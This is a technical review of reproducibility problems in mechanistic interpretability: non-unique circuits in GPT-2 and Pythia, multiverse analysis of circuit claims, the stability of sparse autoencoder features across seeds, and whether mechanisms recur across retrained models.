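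Some of these differences are smaller than they sound. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, giving an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It will look like an OR gate if the threshold for "true" is 0.5, and like an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. Some of the 85 circuits may also be nested, since adding an edge that never changes the answer produces another perfect circuit. But the two algorithms are competing explanations, and the tests could not distinguish between them.

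As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear at scale should show why.

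Choosing the simplest explanation does not always settle which one to accept. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. "Simplest" is also ambiguous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four meanings of a minimal circuit, the strictest of which requires that no smaller circuit be faithful. Even this definition can leave a tie, as with routes P and Q, which both use three gates.

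When several circuits pass the tests equally well, more data does not break the tie. More data does help with noise, because there is one right answer and the estimates approach it. Noise accounts for some of the low overlap between circuits found on resampled prompts. In practice the two problems compound each other, because noise can determine which of two equally good circuits a search keeps.

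### Nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for ties of this kind in GPT-2. They trained a mask to select edges that could do the IOI task with every other edge set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%, which is about twice the overlap expected by chance. Even without the penalty, 20 runs from different random starts averaged 99.95% accuracy, but only 20 edges appeared in all of their circuits.

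They also prove that such circuits should exist if the edges' contributions add up roughly linearly. GPT-2 small has nearly six trillion sets of just three edges, and vastly more sets of a thousand. Among so many, some sets with little in common will have almost the same total effect. The model only has to score one name above the other by some margin, so a small difference in the total doesn't change the answer.

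Chen and colleagues conclude that these circuits are all present and active when the model runs normally, but their evidence for that is weaker. When they removed either circuit, the rest of the model chose the right name only about 46% of the time, although it still contained more than 90% of the other circuit's edges. So what remained of the other circuit wasn't enough to do the task. Perhaps both circuits need the 96 edges they share, or perhaps each works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

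The smallest circuit they found suggests that the second possibility is serious. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 10.7, then to the output, and it is right 86.7% of the time. But Wang and colleagues had classed head 10.7 among those that work against the right answer in the intact model. The three-edge circuit cuts the inputs that determine where this head attends, so the head probably averages over the whole sentence and lowers the score of every name in it, counting "John" twice and "Mary" once. That yields "Mary", but by a different method from the one Wang and colleagues described, so a circuit that is sufficient in isolation may not be what the full model uses.

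Some of the non-uniqueness also comes from weak tests, which more circuits can pass. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, with two objectives. The least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06 when circuits only had to get the name right, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

### Circuits that differ but transfer

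Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, applied all three criteria to a copying task. The model reads five random words and a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and must then produce the target word. The rule is the same for common and rare words. The researchers drew words from four bands based on frequency in the training data, and added a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They obtained 75 circuits, using three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

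They searched for circuits with ACDC, from Conmy and colleagues, which tries removing edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. The resulting circuits looked specialised. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. However, even circuits from the same band were far from identical, with an average index of only 0.385 in the largest model.

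However, the edges found for one band also improved accuracy on the others. The researchers started with the *universal core*, the edges found in all five conditions, then added one band's remaining edges and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. In the largest model, the gain was 0.756 on the band itself and 0.733 elsewhere, a ratio of 97%. The lowest ratio was 81%, in the smallest model. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the mismatch "phantom specialization", meaning that the circuits look specialised but aren't.

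The paper describes the added edges as those found in only one band, which doesn't fit its other results. In every model, the gains equal the entire difference between the core and the full circuit, yet the paper reports elsewhere that single-band edges contribute almost nothing. The test probably added every edge outside the core, including edges that most bands share. If so, it shows that whole circuits transfer, which is still important, but not that the edges unique to each band are useful everywhere.

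Circuits also transfer better from rarer words to more common ones than the other way around. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, slightly better than the circuits found on those words. Circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words, about 11 percentage points below the circuits found there. That loss was 4 to 9 points in the next three models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, since the circuits for rarer words are bigger and contain most of the smaller ones. Results on subject-verb agreement support this explanation, because circuits for rare words weren't consistently bigger on that task and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Still, circuits that lose 11 points on rarer words are not fully interchangeable with the circuits found on those words.

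For the third criterion, they copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But they report this for the layer where the swap worked best, which was at or near the end of the network (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M). By then the stream at that position already holds the answer, so the swap resembles exchanging the final answers of routes P and Q and gives little evidence of how the model reached them.

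#### What the shared core means for a consensus rule

In the same data, a consensus rule that requires presence in all five conditions ($P = 1$) keeps only the universal core. Run alone, this core retained 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Lowering the threshold to three of the five conditions ($P = 0.6$) recovered at least 99% of the lost accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. On subject-verb agreement, the edges found in at least three conditions also recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

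The strict rule, which keeps only the edges found in every run, did worst in the model where a researcher would most want a reliable result. Larger models probably offer more equivalent routes, so ACDC keeps different ones each run and few edges appear in all of them. The rule therefore discards working parts of a mechanism that is present throughout.

#### Could the tests have detected a real difference?

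A method that always finds circuits equivalent would be useless, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case where they knew the mechanisms differed. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. The first cue required the model to copy a word from the prompt, and the second required it to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recalling the table depended on MLP blocks.

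The tests separated the two rules in all six. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from their sizes, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. So the procedure can detect a clean division between heads and MLP blocks, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show it would notice a subtler one in an ordinary pretrained model.

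The result also depends on scoring circuits strictly. Most earlier studies used a coarser score, in which a head or MLP block with even one selected edge keeps all its outgoing connections. Under that score, the accuracy of the largest model's universal core rises from about 12% to about 97%. The smallest gain, in Pythia-70M, was 22 percentage points. Coarse scoring therefore makes an incomplete circuit look complete.

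Bayat Makou and colleagues limit their claim to one family of models and one kind of variation, word frequency. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt, so it can't show whether two bands use an edge at different positions. Circuits had a small advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, when tested on their own band. The advantage vanished under zero ablation, but the three largest models also lost nearly all their accuracy, which left little to measure. Under mean ablation, the advantage grew to about 7 points in two models. It was not statistically significant, but with three samples per band, that is weak evidence that no advantage exists.

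### One task under 15,840 analysis settings

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, published in August 2026, Ajay Mahale mostly varied the method instead of the inputs. The study uses a *multiverse analysis*, which Steegen and colleagues proposed for psychology in 2016. By then, psychologists had realised that an analyst who could make enough undisclosed choices could make almost anything look statistically significant. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the defensible options at each step, runs every combination, and reports the whole spread of results.

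Miller, Chughtai and Saunders had already given reason to suspect a similar problem in interpretability. In their 2024 paper, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, they found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant details of the ablation. Mahale used the software library they released.

The study covers GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Mahale registered the plan before running it and took every option from published software. One search objective crashed on every attempt, leaving 15,840 combinations of settings. More than half of these produced no circuit that met the required score, and 7,561 did. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. That allows nine statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$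 circuits yield statement $c$, the chance that two randomly chosen circuits yield different statements is the *flip rate*:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}.$$

The flip rate was 73.2%. It would be about 89% if nine statements were equally common. Mahale then compared only circuits that shared one setting, to see how much each choice contributed.

| Setting held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
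| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Method of corrupting the input | 70.9% |
| Prompt version | 72.3% |
| Analysis seed | 73.1% |

Fixing the metric removes the most disagreement, and fixing the analysis seed removes almost none. The table doesn't show how often a statement would change if only the seed changed, because all the other settings vary within each row.

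The most common statement, drawn from 41.1% of the circuits, was "early layers, distributed". The next most common, drawn from 28.5%, was "late layers, sparse". These could both describe parts of one mechanism, although Mahale regards them as contradictory. In Wang and colleagues' account, the model detects the repeated name in its early layers and copies the other name in its late ones. A ten-edge circuit may include only the later step, while a 10,000-edge circuit includes the earlier one as well. Circuits of these two sizes make up 60% of the results.

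Size doesn't explain all of the disagreement, however. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the statements for 27.1% of pairs still listed different layers, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of matched size. The search had found some real information about where the behaviour sits, but too little for two analysts to be confident of naming the same layers.

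#### Filability and the EU's documentation duty

Mahale is concerned about what happens when a company submits such a statement to a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". This doesn't require circuits, but a provider could offer them as evidence.

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is 2 August 2028. The EU postponed these dates partly because the technical standards were late, and only one had appeared by October 2026.

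To judge whether circuit evidence is stable enough to submit, Mahale proposes a criterion called *filability*. Let $\pi^*$ be the share of circuits that yield the commonest statement. The statement is filable at tolerance $\alpha$ if

$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

This is a consensus rule that requires the same statement, rather than the same component, to recur across analysis settings. Even the study's loosest tolerance, 0.2, requires 80% agreement, but the main statement reached 41%, and the simplest version, with only two possible answers, reached 73%.

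An advantage of filability is that the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. But it measures only agreement, which is easy to get when the statements are vague. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges yielded the same statement, as did random circuits of those sizes. The share also depends on which settings are counted. Comprehensiveness, a metric that measures how much the behaviour suffers without the circuit, accounted for a quarter of the planned grid but 52% of the surviving circuits, because most circuits under the other metrics were rejected. A provider could raise $\pi^*$ by leaving out settings that disagree, unless someone else decides which settings are defensible.

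### Do the two studies conflict?

Bayat Makou and colleagues raise an objection to the flip rate. If different circuits implement the same computation, the changing statements show only which of several equivalent circuits the search happened to select. Mahale answers that objection with a comparison of two circuits, which were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts but had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.015. Kappa corrects for chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the circuits agree only as often as two unrelated circuits with the same accuracies would. Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally uncorrelated and so can't be interchangeable.

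Kappa can't support that conclusion by itself. If two circuits each get 95% of prompts right and make unrelated mistakes, they agree on 90.5% of prompts but have a kappa of 0. For accurate circuits, kappa mainly measures whether they fail on the same prompts. Two versions of one mechanism could fail on different prompts because each omits different minor edges.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also report low kappas. Among their four larger models, two circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands and near zero for circuits from the same band. This is strange, because circuits for the same words should be at least as alike as circuits for different words. The likely reason is that circuits from the same band came from different samples, each with its own test prompts, so the researchers may have compared results on unrelated prompts.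 Mismatched prompts could also have lowered Mahale's figure. In that study, the analysis seed determines the prompts, and with five seeds and two prompt versions, only about one pair of circuits in ten would share both a seed and a version. Computing kappa for those pairs alone would show whether mismatched prompts lowered the figure.

The circuits also differ in quality. In the copying study, every circuit from models above 70 million parameters recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. In Mahale's study, a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and these chose the right name out of two about 51% of the time. That is close to chance, so their answers were bound to be nearly uncorrelated, and there is no reason to expect circuits that can't do a task to share a mechanism for it. Weak circuits are only part of the explanation, though, because the flip rate was still 43% to 57% among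 circuits of 500 to 2,000 edges.

The most visible remaining difference is that one study varied the inputs and the other mainly varied the method. In Mahale's study, circuits found with the same analysis seed yielded different statements almost as often as circuits overall, so the disagreement can arise without different samples of prompts. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced ACDC with the approximate method EAP-IG, the circuits changed a great deal, with a Jaccard index of 0.28 to 0.60 between the two methods. At ACDC's circuit sizes, the EAP-IG circuits also got only 2% to 15% of answers right in the four larger models. They needed up to five times as many edges to reach half the model's accuracy. At ACDC's sizes, they did better on their own band in some models and worse in others. At the larger sizes, they did better on it in all five models, but by less than 5 percentage points.

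The disagreement probably comes partly from the choice of what to vary and the inclusion of circuits that don't work. The copying study gives good evidence that changing word frequency leaves the mechanism largely the same, and the IOI study gives good evidence that changing the method alters what an analyst would report about the mechanism. These findings are compatible. The tasks also differ, and IOI may have more than one mechanism, since GPT-2 small relies on different signals for the two orders of names.

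A direct test would start with circuits from Mahale's grid that do the task well. The researcher would run each pair on the same prompts under both circuits' types of ablation, then swap values between them at an intermediate step, such as the signal that marks the repeated name. If the swaps worked, the statements about the two circuits would be different descriptions of one mechanism. If both circuits kept their accuracy but the swaps failed, they would be like routes P and Q, and the researcher would still have to find out which one the intact model uses.

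## Recurrence across random seeds

Researchers often describe two different things as stability "across seeds". A new SAE training seed changes only the tool, whereas a new model training seed produces another network, so a finding can survive one and fail the other. (An analysis seed that only selects prompts changes neither.)

### Training the SAE again

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their training seed. An SAE's features come in no particular order, so they first had to match features between SAEs. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once on the encoder vectors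 and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42%. Chance contributes practically nothing to this overlap, because two random directions in Pythia-160M's 768-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

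Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in any one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some features recur in nearly every SAE and others in almost none, and an average such as 42% describes neither group well.

Some features without a counterpart in another SAE were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted where it would be active with a score of 0.865 out of 1, well above the average of 0.72. Yet its closest match in the second SAE responded to something unrelated. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no such feature.

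Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose gave the SAE more features or allowed more of them to be active at once, and rose when they trained it longer.

### Which features come back

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured recurrence for each feature. They trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and took one as a reference. A feature's recurrence was the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a feature stable if its recurrence was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable.

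GPT-2's predictions depended more on stable features than on unstable ones. The researchers removed some features from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Removing stable features worsened predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, but with four times as many removed, they still had more activations in total. The test averages over ordinary text, so it could miss a rarely active feature that matters a great deal when it is active.

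Unstable features mostly responded to the surface of the text. A typical one was active on words beginning with "Tor", while a typical stable one was active on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the resulting features still received descriptions that scored well, but almost none were stable across SAE seeds. A convincing description therefore can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned, while recurrence at least separated the trained model from the untrained one.

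### One plane, two sets of features

A feature can describe something real and still fail to recur when an SAE is trained with a different random seed. Suppose that part of what a model represents lies in a plane, with activations spread evenly in all directions. An SAE can only add positive amounts of its features, so it needs at least three directions to cover the plane. One SAE might learn directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another learns 60°, 180° and 300°, so the two would cover the same plane without sharing a feature.

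Both sets of feature directions can reproduce every point in the plane. But each direction in one set is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other, a cosine of 0.5, so no feature recurs at a threshold of 0.7. The first SAE represents an activation of length 1 at 0° with a single feature, while the second represents it as the sum of two features, at 60° and 300°, each with strength 1. Ablating one feature therefore has different effects in the two SAEs, but removing the whole plane, which does recur, has the same effect in both.

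The choice of arrows is arbitrary only because the activations are spread evenly. If they clustered at 0°, 120° and 240°, the first SAE could describe most of them with one feature instead of two. SAE training favours descriptions with few active features, so runs with different seeds would tend to learn those arrows.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested a similar case with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane had a recurrence of only about 0.25.

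In the real SAEs, the unstable features also occupied a common region, since the directions that best summarised one SAE's unstable features summarised another's nearly as well. But this region is much less specific than a plane. By the researchers' measure, it has about 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, and even a random subspace of that size would capture around 60% of an average direction. Gerasimov and colleagues say the mechanism can produce unstable features, but don't claim that it produces all of them.

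Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that crowded features were more likely to recur across seeds. They had expected the opposite, which the example also suggests because the SAE has more freedom where features crowd together. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds and measured how close each feature was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one was more crowded about 82% of the time. Combining six such measurements from a single SAE raised this to 87%, so researchers can make a fair guess at which features would survive retraining without doing the retraining.

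Lim and colleagues also checked that crowded features weren't just matching a nearby direction. Stable features and their partners were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best partners had a correlation close to zero. The stable features are therefore probably the same across seeds, not just neighbours in a shared region. This doesn't rule out the subspace explanation for the unstable features, since features can share a region of several hundred dimensions without being close together.

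### How to score consistency

Gerasimov and colleagues scored single features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, propose a score for a whole SAE, which they call the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two SAEs with $n$ features each and decoder vectors $a_i$ and $a'_j$, it is

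$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\left|\cos(a_i, a'_j)\right|,$$

where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. It is the average similarity of the features under the best pairing.

Song and colleagues reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 on Pythia-160M and conclude that high consistency is achievable. This isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42% figures, because PW-MCC is an average similarity and those are shares of features that pass a threshold. If 60% of features had perfect partners and the rest had partners with a cosine of 0.5, the PW-MCC would be 0.80, but only 60% of features would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC. As in the other studies, rare features did worse, with average similarity rising from 0.51 for the rarest group of features to 0.96 for the most common.

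The absolute value in the formula can also mislead. In the plane example, each arrow in one SAE is the exact opposite of an arrow in the other, so the PW-MCC is a perfect 1. But an SAE can't subtract a feature, so an arrow at 180° can't replace one at 0°.

The studies disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ most active features for each token and sets the rest to zero, while the older type uses a penalty to keep activations small. Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent, but Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent than the older type. Gerasimov and colleagues counted 52% of features as stable for TopK and 81% for the older type at a similar number of active features, though the older type reconstructed activations less accurately. Some of the disagreement probably comes from how each group trained and scored its SAEs. For example,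 Song and colleagues' older-type SAEs had many features that were almost never active, which lowered their average consistency.

Song and colleagues support their case for TopK with a theorem that two SAEs must learn the same features, apart from order and scale, if three conditions hold. The data must be sufficiently varied, both SAEs must reconstruct it perfectly with $k$ active features, and no two different combinations of $k$ features may produce the same activation. The plane example breaks the last condition because three arrows in a plane are always linearly dependent. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem is compatible with the instability that researchers observe.

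All these scores compare directions, but two features can point the same way and be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared the effects of features from SAEs for two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its partner from another SAE seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners.

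The same comparison at the layer where the SAE sits has a simple formula:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder vectors, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the size of the partner's activations relative to the first feature's. The error reaches its minimum of $1 - c^2\rho^2$ when $r = c\rho$. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, twice the limit, even if both features are active on the same tokens. To pass, a pair needs a decoder cosine of at least 0.87. This quick check disagreed with the full test for at most 1.3% of pairs in the main comparison. So the usual threshold of 0.7 accepts many pairs whose ablations would not be interchangeable.

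### Does a useful decomposition have to be unique?

Song and colleagues want researchers to routinely report a consistency score, and Barez and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside reconstruction error. They argue that interpreting features takes a lot of work, which has to start again if the next SAE has different features. They also argue that any circuit made of features becomes suspect if the features change from run to run.

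Paulo and Belrose instead regard an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", one of several reasonable ways to divide it, rather than a list of what the model really uses. Similarly, a city's postal districts and school districts are both useful ways to divide it, though neither is the true one.

Low consistency across seeds doesn't show that an SAE's features are wrong, and one of Song and colleagues' own experiments supports this to some extent. They gave an SAE 160 features to learn 80 true ones. The best matches to the true features had an average similarity of 0.95, but two such SAEs had a PW-MCC of only 0.77, because spare features allow several good ways of representing the same true features.

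The disagreement between SAEs matters less for claims about what a direction does. If a researcher ablates a direction and the model stops citing court cases, the effect is real whether or not another SAE would have found that direction. Low consistency does undermine the idea that the direction is a basic unit of the model, or that the SAE's list of features is complete. Some researchers hope to check a model's safety by going through all of its features. One SAE's list may have useful entries, but it isn't enough for that purpose when 35% of features are missing from eight other SAEs.

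### Training the model again

The universality hypothesis is the idea that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda tested it on small networks that had learned to combine elements of mathematical groups. The networks all used algorithms from the same family, but which ones each network learned, and in what order, varied with the seed. Most circuits in language models have not been tested this way. According to *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it would exist under another seed.

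Before testing this, one has to decide what would count as the same circuit in another network. Trott lists five kinds of correspondence.

- *Functional:* the parts do the same job.
- *Developmental:* they appear at the same stage of training.
- *Positional:* they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- *Relational:* they connect in the same way to other parts, as induction heads do to previous token heads.
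- *Configurational:* their weights or activations have a similar geometry.

Trott considers only functional consistency strictly necessary. A head that does the same job as a name mover head would still count as one if it appeared in layer 8 of a retrained GPT-2 small.

To try out the scheme, Trott looked for heads that attend to the preceding token. The Pythia models are suitable because their developers released nine training runs with different seeds for each of several model sizes. Trott tested four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In all of them, the heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. Their location varied more. In the smallest model, for example, they appeared in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others.

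Trott reports an average correlation of 0.99 between the training curves of models of the same size. This agreement on timing is less striking than it looks, because any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly. Even models of different sizes reached 0.95. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate them, so whether they serve the same function in different models remains untested.

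Other work also finds that location varies. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) searched the nine training runs of Pythia-14M for attention heads that help distinguish the senses of ambiguous words, and found that the layer containing the most important heads differed between seeds. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), most of the small models trained to match brackets relied on attention in layer 1. One relied on layer 0 instead and was about as accurate.

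Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, studied all the heads in a model instead of one type. They trained 26 varieties of GPT-style model. Most were trained 50 times, but the largest, which was the size of GPT-2 small, was trained five times. For each head in one model, they searched the same layer of another model for the head with the most similar attention weights on 100 prompts, then averaged that similarity over all the retrained models. In one eight-layer model, the average was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models.

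The higher scores in early and late layers may partly reflect more generic heads there, rather than specific heads recurring more reliably. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in these layers resemble other heads in the same layer of the same model, while heads in the middle layers are more distinctive. A head that resembles its neighbours is easy to match in another model.

Replacing the optimiser Adam with AdamW, which applies weight decay differently, made attention heads considerably more stable across seeds in the deeper models and barely changed how well the models predicted text. A claim that training on certain data produces a certain mechanism may therefore hold only for one optimiser.

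Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable than the heads that write to it. They used a different measure for the stream, one that ignores rotations, so the sizes of the two scores aren't directly comparable.

### Nine models and a rotation

The residual stream has no built-in axes. Rotating all of its activations and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it would give a model that computes essentially the same thing. Two training runs therefore have little reason to put the same concept in the same direction. Researchers can directly compare directions from two SAEs trained on the same model, but comparing directions across two models requires first aligning their activations.

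McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested how much aligning activations helps by training an SAE on one of the nine Pythia-70M models and applying it to the others. McCann scored the SAE by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. In most layers, the SAE scored below 0 on the other models. McCann then found the single rotation that best lined up each model's activations with those of the first, and applying it raised the scores to between 0.85 and 0.99.

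McCann concludes that the models share the same features, up to a rotation. The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence for this than they look. In a similar experiment on a tiny model, the SAE scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A high score may therefore show only that two sets of activations have similar means and covariances.

A better test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. The correlation was close to zero before the rotation and averaged between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards, depending on the layer. That is a large improvement, but still well below the 0.90 that Lim and colleagues found for stable features when they retrained only the SAE. So the models' features have something in common, but a rotation accounts for only part of the difference between the models.

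McCann also trained a separate SAE on each model and found that, in the intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a partner with a cosine above 0.5, without any rotation. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because if the models differ by a random rotation, the best partner for a typical feature should have a cosine below 0.2. Perhaps the SAEs all started from the same random weights and stayed partly similar. Paulo and Belrose suspected the same of an earlier study that matched features between layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, after learning that every SAE in the collection it used had the same starting seed. A researcher testing whether features recur across model seeds needs to vary the SAE seed too, because sharing it could make the features match.

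For a causal comparison, McCann trained five of the tiny models to track brackets, with shared input and output weights, and ablated each of ten components. The models gave almost identical answers, but the ablation effects in one model predicted those in the others only moderately, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69. Corresponding components therefore weren't equally important across models.

### Does a claim about one deployed model need other seeds?

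If a researcher claims that certain heads in a company's deployed model identify the indirect object, one can argue that other training runs have no bearing on the claim.

1. The claim is true or false because of what the deployed model's own weights do on the inputs it covers.
2. Training from another model seed produces new weights and leaves the deployed ones as they were.
3. The new model can therefore work differently without making the claim false.
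4. So recurrence across model seeds is irrelevant to the claim.

The argument runs the other way for the claim that training this kind of model on this kind of text produces such heads.

1. The claim covers all the models that the training procedure could produce.
2. Each model seed yields one of them.
3. A mechanism in one model could be nearly universal or a rare accident, and examining that model more closely won't reveal which.
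4. So the claim needs evidence from several model seeds.

The number of seeds needed depends on how general the claim is. If a mechanism appears in all of nine training runs, one can be 95% confident that it occurs in at least 72% of such runs. That lower bound rises to 94% with fifty runs out of fifty, but with one run out of one, it is only 5%.

The unusual bracket-matching model illustrates both arguments. The claim that attention in layer 0 matches the brackets would be correct for that model but wrong as a description of what training usually produces. Bali and colleagues warn that without evidence from several training runs, circuits may be "stochastic artifacts". This term conflates circuits that arise from a chance initialization with circuits that the analysis itself produces. Only the second kind would undermine a claim about that particular model, because the model does use the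 first kind.

Trott considers the objection that interpretability might be about individual models, and accepts that findings would then not need to generalise. He replies that most researchers want general findings. That is probably true of the field, but a company or regulator assessing a single model may not want them.

#### What recurrence does to the prior

The argument about the deployed model has a gap between its third and fourth steps. The third step shows that the claim could be true without recurring elsewhere, but it doesn't follow that recurrence is irrelevant. If eight out of nine similar models contain a mechanism, it is reasonable to expect it in the tenth before looking. Trott makes the related point that correspondences between models can strengthen confidence in a result.

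Bayes' theorem shows how much recurrence matters. Suppose that before looking at any model, the researcher considers every rate of occurrence from 0 to 100% equally likely. If the mechanism then appears in $s$ of $n$ other training runs, the probability that the deployed model has it is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose also that a test on the deployed model is three times as likely to succeed if the claim is true as if it is false.

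| Other training runs with the mechanism | Before testing the deployed model | After one successful test | After five independent successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| None examined | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.996 |
| 8 of 9 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.999 |

When a researcher has only one weak test of the model, the other runs determine whether the claim is probably true or probably false. After five independent tests, the other runs hardly matter, and even a mechanism absent from all nine other models is very likely to be present in this one. The reply therefore shows that recurrence is relevant, but not that it should be required. Researchers have a reason to look at other models if they can't test the deployed model thoroughly, but very little reason otherwise.

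The calculation also assumes that the other models came from the same training procedure. Developers of large models seldom release even a second training run, so in practice researchers compare the deployed model with smaller or older ones, which provide weaker evidence about it. And if researchers examine every model with the same flawed tool, the same error can recur in all of them and wrongly raise the prior.

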